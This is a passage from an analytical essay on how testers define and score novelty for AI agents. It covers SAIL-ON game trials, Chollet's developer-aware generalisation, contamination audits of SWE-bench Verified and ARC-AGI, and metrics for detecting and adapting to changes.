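Before testing how an agent copes with something new, a tester has to choose a change, and what she has to check about it depends on her view of novelty. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes trials of 100 games of Monopoly, one of the SAIL-ON test games. In each trial, evaluators altered the game at some point and kept the alteration until the trial ended. Suppose they add a third die.

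| View | What the tester has to establish | What would show it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the environment | Three-dice Monopoly differs from the ordinary game | A comparison of the two sets of rules | The agent may already know both games |
| Difference from the agent's history | The agent has met nothing close enough to a three-dice game | A full experience record, a measure of difference and a threshold | The record may be incomplete or secret |
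| Gap in the agent's knowledge | The agent can neither recall nor infer the relevant facts | A check on what its program can derive, or on its predictions before the change | Asking an agent about a third die may tip it off |

On the knowledge view, the tester also has to decide which facts are relevant. An agent can't infer from the ordinary rules that someone will add a die, but it may well be able to infer the consequences, such as the average roll rising from 7 to 10.5. The added die would then be novel to the agent, but most of its consequences would not be.

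The agent's performance after the change can't show whether the change was new to it. An agent may fail because it plays Monopoly badly, or succeed by luck. Xue (2024), in *Advancing AI Capabilities for Dynamic Physical Environments*, recommends that testers first measure an agent in the unchanged environment, to tell a failure to adapt from an inability to do the basic task. This baseline helps explain failures more than successes. A good player that keeps winning with three dice may have adapted at once, trained on the variant, or used a strategy that doesn't depend on the dice.

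### New to the system, or to its developer as well

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. He notes that "encountered" is ambiguous and distinguishes two abilities. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations the system itself has not encountered. *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

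Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs and writes fixed rules for telling them apart. The finished program has never processed a picture, so all pictures are new to it, including those 1,000. It would make little sense to credit the program with generalising to pictures its author had studied, so Chollet would measure its errors on other pictures. He notes that if we count the developer as part of the system, generalising to what is new to the system is the same as generalising to what is new to both the system and its developer.

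In the terms of the earlier discussion of nested records, a developer-aware test adds the developer's record to the system's.

Chollet applies the distinction to people too, treating evolutionary history as the counterpart of a developer's experience. A person therefore shows developer-aware generalisation by handling situations that earlier humans never faced. Driving a car is presumably an example.

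His definition mentions what a developer has *encountered*, but elsewhere he asks for tasks that are *unknown* to the developers, and for systems that can handle what their creators could not have *foreseen*. A developer who imagines a third die and writes code for it has foreseen the change without encountering it. Test designers need the stricter condition, that developers could not have foreseen the change, because a developer can prepare a system for anything she foresees.

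### How foresight gets into a system that has met nothing

In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developer solves the abstract form of the problem and writes the solution as a program. Intelligence tests for people assume that the test-taker hasn't practised, but a developer can in effect practise on a program's behalf.

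The Monopoly evaluators tried to prevent this by not telling the developers which changes to expect. But Gopalakrishnan and colleagues knew the general idea and prepared for it. Their agent chooses moves by estimating the value of the position each would lead to, and they made this estimate depend on features of the game that might change, such as rents and the number of properties in a set. They also wrote code to check for an added or missing die, extra sides on a die, and altered odds.

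A third die would therefore be new to this agent on the history view, since it had never rolled three dice, and under the Tufts formula, since it couldn't derive that a die would appear. But the developers would have foreseen the die, and much of the agent's response would be their work.

The results are compatible with this worry but don't prove it. When the evaluators changed attributes such as rents, the agent detected between 75 and 90 per cent of the changes, depending on difficulty. When they introduced new classes of objects or actions, which are harder to anticipate, it detected between 40 and 48 per cent. But the best rival agents also did much better on the easy and medium attribute changes than on new classes, so attribute changes may be easier to spot. The clearest sign of a limit is the agent's win rate with the hardest new classes, which was 28.9 per cent, compared with 43.2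 per cent for its best rival. This was the only kind of change for which a rival won more often.

Allowing for changes is good engineering for a company that wants a robust product, not cheating. But the score then measures both the developers' foresight and the agent's ability to adapt, so a tester interested in the agent needs a way to separate the two.

Chollet describes a second way to get a high score without general ability, which is to use more training data. He imagines a table that stores many situations, each with a suitable action. When a new situation arrives, the system looks up the most similar stored one and copies its action. With unlimited training data, such a table could play any video game, but it couldn't do anything outside the situations the data cover.

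### Four safeguards

Test designers have four main ways to keep a change new to the system, and each prevents only some kinds of preparation.

*Concealment* prevents developers from writing code for a specific change. Evaluators relied on it to test the Monopoly agent and the Tufts agent. Developers can still prepare for kinds of change that they can guess. Concealment is also weaker against a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text. People write about variant rules for board games online, and a model may have learned from those pages even if none of its developers has read them.

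Chollet objects that many *held-out tasks*, which the tester keeps back from training, are too similar to the training tasks. CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, for example, test agents on game levels they haven't seen, but the same program generates the training and test levels. Developers can use that program to make as many levels as they like. The agent hasn't seen the exact test levels, but they differ little from thousands it has played.

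*Resetting* means restoring a saved copy of the agent before each trial, so that what it learned in one trial can't help it in the next. This is easy for a program whose memory is a file. But the developers still remember which changes their agent handled badly last time. Resetting also doesn't remove what a language model learned from the web in training, because the saved copy already contains it.

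*Checks on training data* address this last problem. The best check is to search the data for the test material, but companies rarely publish their data. An outsider can instead ask the model to reproduce the material. If the model does so word for word, it has almost certainly seen the material, but a failure is very weak evidence that it hasn't.

### Programming problems that models had seen

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a bug that people reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix that passes hidden tests. The projects are public and many companies train models on them, so a model may have been trained on the original fix. Epoch AI rates the risk of this *contamination*, meaning test material in the training data, as high.

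OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) audits a benchmark that OpenAI had helped to create. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the problem, the original repair and the tests, and it tried different ways to draw out details over 15 turns. Another model graded how much each reply revealed. For cases of strong contamination, a further check looked for signs that GPT-5 had given the answer away.

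All three models could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of its description and the repair, including the line numbers. The audit shows that the models had been exposed to some of the 500 problems, but OpenAI doesn't report how many.

Defects in the benchmark provided another kind of evidence. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4 per cent had serious faults. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features that the description didn't mention. Someone with only the description should usually fail such problems.

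GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that the software had probably gained this parameter around version 4.1, so the change was probably in its training data.

The audit is better evidence of what the models remembered than of what they had seen in training. A problem that a model trained on and forgot is new to it on the knowledge view but not on the history view. A model may also partly retain a repair, benefiting from it without being able to recite it. OpenAI compares this to students who see exam questions in advance and do better even if they don't memorise the answers. Asking the model about the repair won't reveal this benefit.

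OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It has since audited that benchmark too. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and we can't tell from the rise alone how much of it came from better programming.

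### Colour names for numbers

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs tests meant to resist memorisation. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and the foundation bases official scores on tasks it hasn't published.

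Models receive the grids as arrays of digits. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and described 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those digits. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, conclude that ARC material was well represented in the model. They can't say whether this was deliberate, or how much it raised the score.

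The colours are good evidence that the model had learned ARC's format, which isn't very surprising, since the public tasks have been available since 2019. The colours don't show that the model had seen any private task.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) raises a more serious worry. A company could repeatedly have a model invent ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of tasks, most private tasks would be close to something in the training data, and the model would hardly need to adapt during the test. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally", but the colour names are the only specific evidence it gives.

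If it has happened, the private tasks were new to the models only in the sense that no model had seen those exact grids. Most of them would count as familiar under a stricter standard for novelty. Keeping a task secret protects it only against exact repetition, so the foundation concludes that private tasks must come from outside the range of the public ones.

### Games designed to be unfamiliar

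ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can, at most, press a few keys and select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Of the games, 25 are public. Another 55 are *semi-private*, meaning the foundation uses them to test companies' models over the internet, and the other 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition.

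The foundation takes several steps to keep the games new:

- It writes each game to differ from existing video games and from its own earlier games.
- It leaves out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and doesn't publish the games' names.
- It gives the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones.
- It never reports scores on the public games as official results.

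Parts of the games are familiar, because players can rely on what the foundation calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level the first time they see it.

The foundation considers two games too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test compares games with each other, without reference to any agent.

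The threshold seems very lenient. Suppose the shortest programs that solve two games have 400 and 600 lines, or 1,000 together. A program that solves both must have at least 600 lines, because it also solves the second game, so it saves at most 40 per cent. With the shortest possible programs, the test could reject a pair only if one program were the shortest solution to both games. In practice, people and machines write longer programs than they need to, so the test may reject more pairs. It is still better at finding near-duplicates than at showing that two games require different ideas.

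The foundation also restricts how developers may prepare their systems, because it worries about two kinds of *overfitting*, in which a system does well on a test for reasons that don't carry over to anything else. Developers may have prepared a system for particular public games, or for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on imitations of them. The official ranking therefore covers general-purpose models, and the foundation describes it in Chollet's terms as a test of developer-aware generalisation on a new domain.

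An early experiment supports the caution. The foundation hired researchers to build *harnesses*, software that sits between a model and a game and controls what the model receives and remembers. The researchers worked with three public games and then ran the harnesses on all 25. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one. On another, it scored 0.0 per cent either way. The foundation takes this as evidence that harnesses don't transfer to unseen games. But neither game is among the three it lists as the researchers' targets, so the harness seems to have transferred to the first.

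### Scores, and what they say about prior exposure

Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50 per cent, when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, up from the previous record of 7.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation credited stronger reasoning. It also notes that, unlike earlier models, Opus 5 was developed after the benchmark's format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles.

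Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, give some support to that suspicion. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on these games than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

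The most recent scores are much higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

The gap between the two scores probably has more to do with memory than with prior exposure. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. The games were equally new in both conditions on the history view, but on the knowledge view, a model that loses part of its reasoning has to work some things out again, so more of the same game is new to it.

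Chollet had already proposed a rule for such software after a similar dispute over an earlier OpenAI model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark's format, but accepts general settings that the company offers to all its users and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. This extends the idea of developer-aware generalisation from the model to the software around it.

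Nobody has shown that GPT-6 Astra had seen the semi-private games before it was tested. But the foundation can't test a model that runs only on a company's computers without sending the games to those computers, and it acknowledges a small risk of leaks. It has now tested several generations of models on the same 55 games. The fully private games avoid this risk only because the foundation doesn't use them to test such models. A game can therefore stop being new to a company's systems as a result of testing.

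### Rating a change without a particular agent

A tester also needs to know whether a system had a fair chance of noticing a change. In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021) propose a rating they call "agent independent" because they calculate it without collecting data from agents.

They work with Angry Birds, in which the player uses a slingshot to shoot birds at pigs sheltered by structures of wood, ice and stone. The changes they study leave an object's appearance alone and alter a physical property, such as how much wood bounces. A player can then notice the change only by making something move. The calculation for a given level has four steps:

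1. Find the objects that a bird can hit directly, without another object in the way.
2. For each of these, work out which other objects would move if a bird hit it.
3. Decide whether any of the movements would reveal the change. Altered friction shows when a stone block slides, for example, but not when it simply falls.
4. Turn the results into a difficulty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the hardest.

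The last step averages two numbers, each divided by the number of birds. The first adds up, shot by shot, the share of reachable objects that would reveal nothing, stopping at the first shot for which at least one object would reveal the change. The second counts the shots wasted before the change can show, assuming the player always aims at the object whose fall or collision gives the most information.

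Suppose a level has four birds. On the first shot, no reachable object would reveal the change. On the second, one of the four reachable objects would, and it is also the most informative target. The first number is (1 + ¾) ÷ 4, or about 0.44. The second number is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, because one shot was wasted. The difficulty is their average, about 0.34.

Pinto and colleagues compared the ratings with the performance of 20 volunteers, since no suitable AI agents were publicly available. The volunteers first played ten ordinary levels as often as they liked, then played 15 changed levels once each and reported anything they noticed. In some changed levels the pigs fell more slowly, in others wood was four times as bouncy, and in the rest stone was five times as hard to destroy. The researchers had generated 100 levels for each change and sorted them by their ratings into easy, medium and hard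 thirds.

The volunteers detected all three changes most often in the easy levels and least often in the hard ones. Everybody noticed the slow pigs in the easy levels and nobody did in the hard ones. The volunteers also mostly needed more shots in the harder levels, except with the stone, where they needed fewer in the medium levels than in the easy ones. Pinto and colleagues say that some players noticed the harder stone early but kept shooting to make sure.

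This is reasonable support for the ranking, though the sample was small. The volunteers knew they were looking for changes, which makes detection easier than it would be for a robot at work. They also met each change in several levels, and the researchers don't describe any way to keep earlier levels from affecting later ones. Someone who had spotted bouncy wood once would presumably look for it again, and a tester can't reset a person as she can a program. Varying the order of play between volunteers would have spread this effect across the difficulty levels.

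### Whether the rating makes the agent unnecessary

The difficulty rating doesn't depend on which agent takes the test, so two laboratories would give the same level the same rating. But Pinto and colleagues calculate it for an imaginary player who fully understands how objects normally move, notices every departure from that, and can act only by shooting birds one at a time. This player resembles the optimal Cart-Pole agent that Boult and colleagues used to measure how different two worlds are.

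They describe the result as a lower bound on difficulty, since real players are less perceptive than the imaginary player. The bound holds for players with no special information. But an agent whose developers expected bouncy wood could aim at wood first, while the imaginary player aims wherever it expects to learn most. The informed agent might then find the change in fewer shots than the rating implies.

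The rating also requires the designers to first specify which property of which objects they changed from the ordinary game. If an agent had trained for a year with bouncy wood, every level would keep its rating, even though bouncy wood would be familiar to the agent. A tester therefore can't use the method to determine whether a change is new to the system under test.

The environment-based view has some support, because a tester can specify a change, and work out whether anyone with a given set of actions could detect it, without knowing anything about the system's past. For example, if no bird can reach the changed object and nothing else can disturb it, no player could notice the change, whatever the player had learned. But to call the change new to a particular system, the tester needs evidence about that system's training and its developers, which people outside the company usually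 don't have for models trained on much of the web.

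## Scoring detection and adaptation under each view

After choosing a change, a tester has to decide what counts as a good response to it. Researchers usually score detection separately from the agent's performance on its task after the change, which they call *adaptation* or *reaction*.

### The trial protocol

Many of the tests that came out of SAIL-ON follow the same procedure. Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set it out in general terms and tried it on Angry Birds. The agent first trains on ordinary tasks. A *trial* then runs like this:

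1. The agent receives ordinary tasks one after another, without knowing how many there will be.
2. At some point the tester switches to changed tasks and doesn't announce it. Every later task in the trial has the same change.
3. The agent attempts each task once, in the given order. The tester records its score on the task and its estimate of the probability that a change has occurred.
4. When the trial ends, the tester resets the agent to its initial state.

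The agent also gives a threshold, and any estimate above it counts as an alarm. The agent knows that a trial contains only one change, but not when the change comes or what it is. In the Angry Birds experiment, each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones. Two agents, A and B, played 50 trials for each of 18 changes.

Pinto and colleagues assume that the agent has never trained on the changed tasks. If that holds, each changed task is also outside the agent's history, and the views of novelty disagree much less about which trials contain a novelty. Testers often can't guarantee that the assumption holds, particularly for language models.

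### Why ordinary accuracy misleads

Scoring detection by how many tasks an agent correctly labels as ordinary or changed can favour an agent that detects nothing. Suppose a trial has 10 ordinary tasks followed by 100 changed ones. An agent that raises the alarm on the first task and never withdraws it labels 100 of the 110 tasks correctly, or 91 per cent. A second agent that raises the alarm only after the first 53 changed tasks labels 57 correctly, or 52 per cent. Only the second agent detected anything, since the first would have raised the same alarm if nothing had changed.

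*Balanced accuracy* averages an agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks with its accuracy on changed ones. It ranks the two agents correctly, at 50 and 73.5 per cent. But an agent that never raises the alarm also scores 50 per cent, and Pinto and colleagues think agents that always or never raise the alarm should score zero.

Their experiment produced real cases of this kind. Agent A scored 93 per cent for accuracy on one change, although it raised a false alarm in 16 per cent of trials. It scored 16 per cent on another change, which it never correctly detected. Agent B scored only 14 per cent on a change it correctly detected in 54 per cent of trials.

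Pinto and colleagues therefore score whole trials. A trial is *correctly detected* if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. They use three measures:

- CDT = correctly detected trials ÷ all trials
- WDT = trials with an alarm before the change ÷ all trials
- IDN = the average, over correctly detected trials only, of the number of changed tasks the agent let pass before its first alarm

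CDT and WDT don't add up to 100 per cent, because in some trials the agent never raises an alarm. CDT doesn't depend on how many ordinary or changed tasks a trial contains, and a false alarm counts the same whether it comes one task or fifteen tasks before the change.

IDN measures detection delay, and its best value is 0. In NovPhy, Gamage and colleagues use nearly the same measure but also count the task on which the agent reports novelty, so their best value is 1. Comparing delays across the two papers requires subtracting one from NovPhy's.

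Neither version counts the trials that an agent missed. An agent that detects the change at once in one trial out of 50, and misses it in the other 49, has a perfect delay. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer an agent with a high CDT and a long delay to one with a low CDT and a short delay, because they think the first has more room to improve. That is sensible for a research programme, but the owner of a delivery robot might not count such late detection as detection. Agent B detected the change in 54 per cent of trials, and in those trials it took about 53 changed levels on average to do so.

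The Monopoly evaluators called their measure "novelty detection accuracy", but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues define it in the same way as CDT.

### Forty trials and their correct answers

CDT assumes that the agent should raise an alarm in every trial with a change. Whether that is right depends on what the alarm is meant to signal.

Suppose a tester runs 40 trials, each with a change, and the agent raises no false alarms. It raises no alarm in 10 trials where its sensors cannot register the change, or in 6 where it remembers the change from training. It raises the alarm in the other 24.

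| The agent should raise the alarm if | Trials that qualify | Alarms in those trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment changed | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| The environment changed in a way the agent could observe | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| The agent could observe the change and did not already know it | 24 | 24 | 100% |

The agent did the same things in every row, and only the denominator differs.

The framework of Boult and colleagues gives slightly different figures because it compares states with the agent's experience record. If the record includes the 6 familiar changes, they are not world novelties, and the agent flagged 24 of the remaining 34, or 71 per cent. Neither the familiar changes nor the 10 hidden ones are observation novelties, which leaves 24, and the agent flagged all of them. A tester who reports "detection of world novelty" should say whether she means any change in the environment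 or a world novelty in the framework's sense.

Under the knowledge view, the score depends on whether a change must be observable to count as novel. The agent couldn't infer the 10 hidden changes from what it knew. If they count as novel for that reason, the denominator is again 34 and the score is 71 per cent. The score reaches 100 per cent only if the tester also requires that the agent could observe the change.

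The choice of standard matters more if the agent reports familiar changes. Suppose it had also reported a change in the 6 familiar trials. Its score would rise from 60 to 75 per cent by the environmental standard, but those reports would be 6 false alarms by the standard in the last row, because nothing in these trials was new to the agent. Developers who train an agent to do well on the environmental standard may get a system that reports every change it learned to handle long ago.

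A scoring rule can easily fail to match the definition of novelty it accompanies, as in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023). The paper holds that nothing is novel "in and of itself", only in comparison with something else, such as an agent's experience or memory. In its simulated mission, an AI-controlled jet has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers, and the novelty might be a longer missile range. But the paper's scoring table lists "yes" for accurate detection when the agent wins or aborts the mission, and "no" when the mission fails. A jet could detect the longer range and still be shot down, or win without detecting it because the missile missed.

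They also plan to draw the new range at random, and suggest a mean of 50 km and a standard deviation of 2 km for the easy version. Elsewhere they imagine an agent that believes 50 km is the maximum. Half of the easy draws would violate none of that agent's beliefs. Under the agent-relative definition they start from, a tester would be wrong to count the agent's failure to report novelty in those cases as a miss.

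### Scoring the reaction

To score the reaction, testers need something to compare it with. Pinto and colleagues use a *baseline agent*, one that is competent in the unchanged environment but may not be able to handle the change. Their simplest measure is *novelty reaction performance*, calculated for each trial and then averaged:

NRP = agent's average score after the change ÷ (baseline's average score before the change + agent's average score after the change)

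Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report a measure with the same name and a different formula. In the Monopoly study, it is the agent's win rate after the change divided by the baseline's win rate before it. Suppose the baseline wins 0.60 of its games before the change and the agent wins 0.45 afterwards:

- Angry Birds formula: 0.45 ÷ (0.60 + 0.45) = 0.43
- Monopoly formula: 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

An agent that matches the baseline scores 0.5 on the Angry Birds formula and 1 on the other. A reader who mistook a 0.75 on the other formula for an Angry Birds score would conclude that the agent did three times as well as the baseline, when it did worse.

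For a single trial, we can convert the plain ratio *r* into the Angry Birds score, which is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). Averages over several trials don't convert this way, and the two formulas can rank agents differently. Suppose the baseline wins 0.40 of its games before the change in each of two trials. One agent wins none of its games after the change in one trial and 0.80 in the other, so its ratios are 0 and 2, which average 1.0. Another agent wins 0.36 in both trials, so its average ratio is 0.9. On the Angry Birds formula, the first agent averages 0.33 and the second 0.47, which reverses the ranking. Averaging the plain ratios rewards an occasional large gain more than averaging the Angry Birds scores does.

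Both formulas compare performance after the change with performance before it, so their scores depend partly on whether the change makes the game easier or harder. Pinto and colleagues call a change a *bonus* if the best agents can do better after it than the baseline did before, a *hazard* if even the best agents do worse, and *neutral* otherwise. An agent can score below 0.5 on a hazard despite adapting very well, or above 0.5 on a bonus without adapting.

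They add two measures to deal with this. *Asymptotic* reaction performance (ANRP) replaces the baseline's earlier score with its score on the same changed tasks, and uses only the last part of the trial. *Double-ended* reaction performance (DNRP) compares the agent with itself:

ANRP = agent's late score ÷ (baseline's late score + agent's late score)

DNRP = agent's late score ÷ (agent's early score + agent's late score)

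"Early" and "late" refer to the first 10 and last 10 changed tasks in the Angry Birds experiment. On one hazard, agent B did very poorly by the standard of the ordinary game (NRP 0.12) but very well compared with the baseline agents under the same change (ANRP 0.74). It did about as well on the early changed levels as on the late ones (DNRP 0.50).

### Doing well without adapting

Pinto and colleagues say a DNRP near 0.5 means that the agent either didn't adjust or reacted as soon as the change came. They give both readings to similar results. They describe Agent B as adapting at once to one change, where its ANRP was 0.57 and its DNRP was 0.49, and as adapting without improvement to the hazard, where its ANRP was 0.74 and its DNRP was 0.50. A DNRP near 0.5 could also mean that the agent was already familiar with the change.

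Three invented agents illustrate the problem. Each wins 0.60 of its Monopoly games before the tester adds a third die.

| Agent | First changed games | Last changed games | All changed games | NRP | ANRP | DNRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, which doesn't learn | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Learner, which has never met a third die | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
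| Veteran, which has trained with three dice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The veteran has the best NRP and ANRP, although only the learner adapted during the test. On the environment-based view, both faced the same novelty and the veteran handled it better, which is useful to know when choosing a Monopoly player. On the history and knowledge views, the veteran faced nothing new, so its trial doesn't measure how it copes with novelty and a tester should leave it out. DNRP distinguishes the veteran from the learner, but it would give the same 0.50 to the veteran and to an agent that had never seen a third die and worked out the consequences on the first roll.

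The Monopoly results can also be read in several ways. The agent won 76.5 per cent of its games before any change. When evaluators changed how the game was represented, for example by moving properties around the board, it detected the hardest changes in only 32 per cent of trials but won 81.6 per cent of its games. Its estimates depend on the current board, so it may not have needed to notice the changes. The changes may also have made the game easier for it. The baseline's win rate under the same changes isn't reported, so this can't be ruled out.

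### What NovPhy, NovelGym and NovGrid measure

Gamage and colleagues try to make sure that an agent can't succeed in NovPhy by carrying on as before. They pair every changed task with an ordinary one, and the sequence of physical events that solves the ordinary task doesn't solve the changed one. If gravity points upwards, for example, a ball that used to roll down a ramp has to roll up it. They acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, because an agent can detect the change just by noticing that its usual solution has stopped working. To test detection properly, they suggest separate trials in which the old solution still works.

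Gamage and colleagues run trials in two settings. In the *informed* setting, the tester tells the agent when the change comes and scores only its adaptation. In the *uninformed* setting, the agent has to notice the change for itself. They measure adaptation by the share of tasks the agent passes, either over the last changed tasks (asymptotic performance) or over all of them (the area under the success curve). If an agent fails the first 30 of 40 changed tasks and passes the last 10, its asymptotic performance is 1 and its area is 0.25. The area is useful because it is higher for agents that adapt faster, but if the change is inverted gravity, an agent that had already practised with it would score 1 on both measures. Gamage and colleagues guard against this by training learning agents only on ordinary tasks, but a tester who didn't train the agent needs some other safeguard.

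NovelGym has five measures, all based on an agent's success rate or the time it takes:

- its success rate before the change, once training has settled
- the *impact* of the change, meaning its success rate before minus its success rate immediately after
- the time it takes to adapt
- its success rate once it has adapted
- the difference between the time it needs for the task before the change and after adapting

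Goel and colleagues compared two *hybrid* agents, which act by planning and start learning only when an action fails, with two *transfer* agents, which learned the whole task by trial and error and kept learning after the environment changed. When only an axe could break trees, the transfer agents' success rate immediately fell to zero, while the hybrid agents' fell by 69 and 83 percentage points. The hybrid agents also adapted sooner, in about 70,000 steps compared with 114,000 or more. Goel and colleagues say that the hybrid agents adapted faster to every novelty, but by their own figures, when the crafting table was on fire, one transfer agent needed about 127,000 steps and both hybrid agents needed over 250,000.

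The most revealing result concerns a chest containing everything needed for a pogo stick. The hybrid agents' old plan still worked, so no action failed and they never investigated the chest. Goel and colleagues print a dash in place of these agents' scores, explaining that the chest is not a novelty for them. By NovelGym's own definition it was, because the agents had never met the chest and couldn't have derived what was inside. An environmental standard would have exposed the missed opportunity, although the transfer agents saved only about three steps with the chest.

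(That saving appears as a negative number. The printed formula would make it positive, but the results treat lower values as better, so the sign seems to be reversed.)

In *NovGrid*, a toolkit for changing simple grid games, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) define novelty as a sudden change in the environment's mechanics or properties, and they count an agent's sensors and body as part of the environment. Their first measure, *resilience*, is how much better the trained agent does than a random agent in the changed game before it has learned anything there. They also measure the trained agent's performance after one more game and once learning has settled, and the number of steps learning takes to settle.

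A standard learning agent trained for 500,000 steps in a game where one key opened a door, and then the game changed so that a different key opened it. The agent's resilience was 0.05, so it was barely better than a random agent, which never earned any reward. It reached 0.22 after one game and took about 300,000 steps to settle at about 0.8.

Resilience and impact come closest to revealing a veteran, because testers measure them before the agent has had time to learn. But a good value can also mean the change is harmless, as a moderate change in gravity is in Cart-Pole, or that the agent's strategy works in both the original and the changed game. Balloch and colleagues mention that an agent trained on randomised grids may not suffer when the goal moves.

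Goel and colleagues say that testers should control for what agents know and perceive, and compare each agent with others of similar abilities that have no means of handling novelty. The five measures don't include these controls, so the tester has to build them into the experiment. The cleanest way is to train a twin with the same design and amount of training but no exposure to anything like the change. If the original does much better than its twin right after the change, its earlier exposure probably explains the difference. If both do well, the tester can run a baseline agent in the changed game to see whether the change hurts performance.

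NovGrid also needs an estimate of the most reward an agent can earn after a change. A change that requires two keys instead of one makes the shortest solution longer, so even an agent that plays perfectly may earn less than before. Training another agent from scratch in the changed game would provide that estimate.

### Whether agent-relative scores excuse ignorance and poor sensors

Critics of agent-relative scoring can point to the last row of the table of 40 trials, where the agent missed 16 changes and still scored 100 per cent. Suppose a second robot has a cheaper camera that can register only 16 of the 40 changes, none of which it already knows. If it flags all 16, it also scores 100 per cent, although it noticed a third fewer changes than the first. A robot with its camera covered would have nothing to detect, so it could not miss anything. Knowing less can also raise an agent's score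 if only contradicted expectations count as novel, as with the Tufts agent and the new walls.

The objection is right about any single agent-relative score used to choose a product. If a warehouse floor is wet, the people working there care little whether the robot could have known.

Part of the reply is that the scores have different uses. A buyer can use the environmental score of 60 per cent to estimate how often the system will notice changes like these, but a developer can't use it to decide what to fix. Of the 16 silent trials, 10 point to the need for a better sensor, and the other 6 may need no repair. Nothing is wrong with the detection software, which flagged every change that was both observable and unfamiliar, but a developer who saw only the 60 per cent might spend months improving it. Reporting all the counts (40 changes, 30 observable, 24 observable and unfamiliar, 24 flagged)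 serves both people, and anyone who distrusts the exclusions can ignore them.

Under this reply, testers also must not exclude a trial by inferring from an agent's silence that it couldn't observe the change or already knew it. Otherwise they could explain away every miss, and every agent would score 100 per cent. To show that a change was unobservable, a tester can check whether the best possible detector would find any trace of it in the agent's sensor readings. To show that it was familiar, she needs a training record, or an agent that behaves correctly under the change from the first moment. That evidence is often missing, and then she can defend only the environmental score.

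The score should also depend on who chose the sensors. If a tester gives every agent the same four numbers in Cart-Pole, it would be unfair to blame an agent for missing a fifth. If a company saves money on a camera, a score for its whole product should include the camera's blind spots.

### Changing the rules on a language model

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 give agents built on language models a task and change its rules partway through. In all the tests described here, the environment determines the correct answer, through a hidden rule or an automatic check of the result. The tests differ in how much the model knows beforehand.

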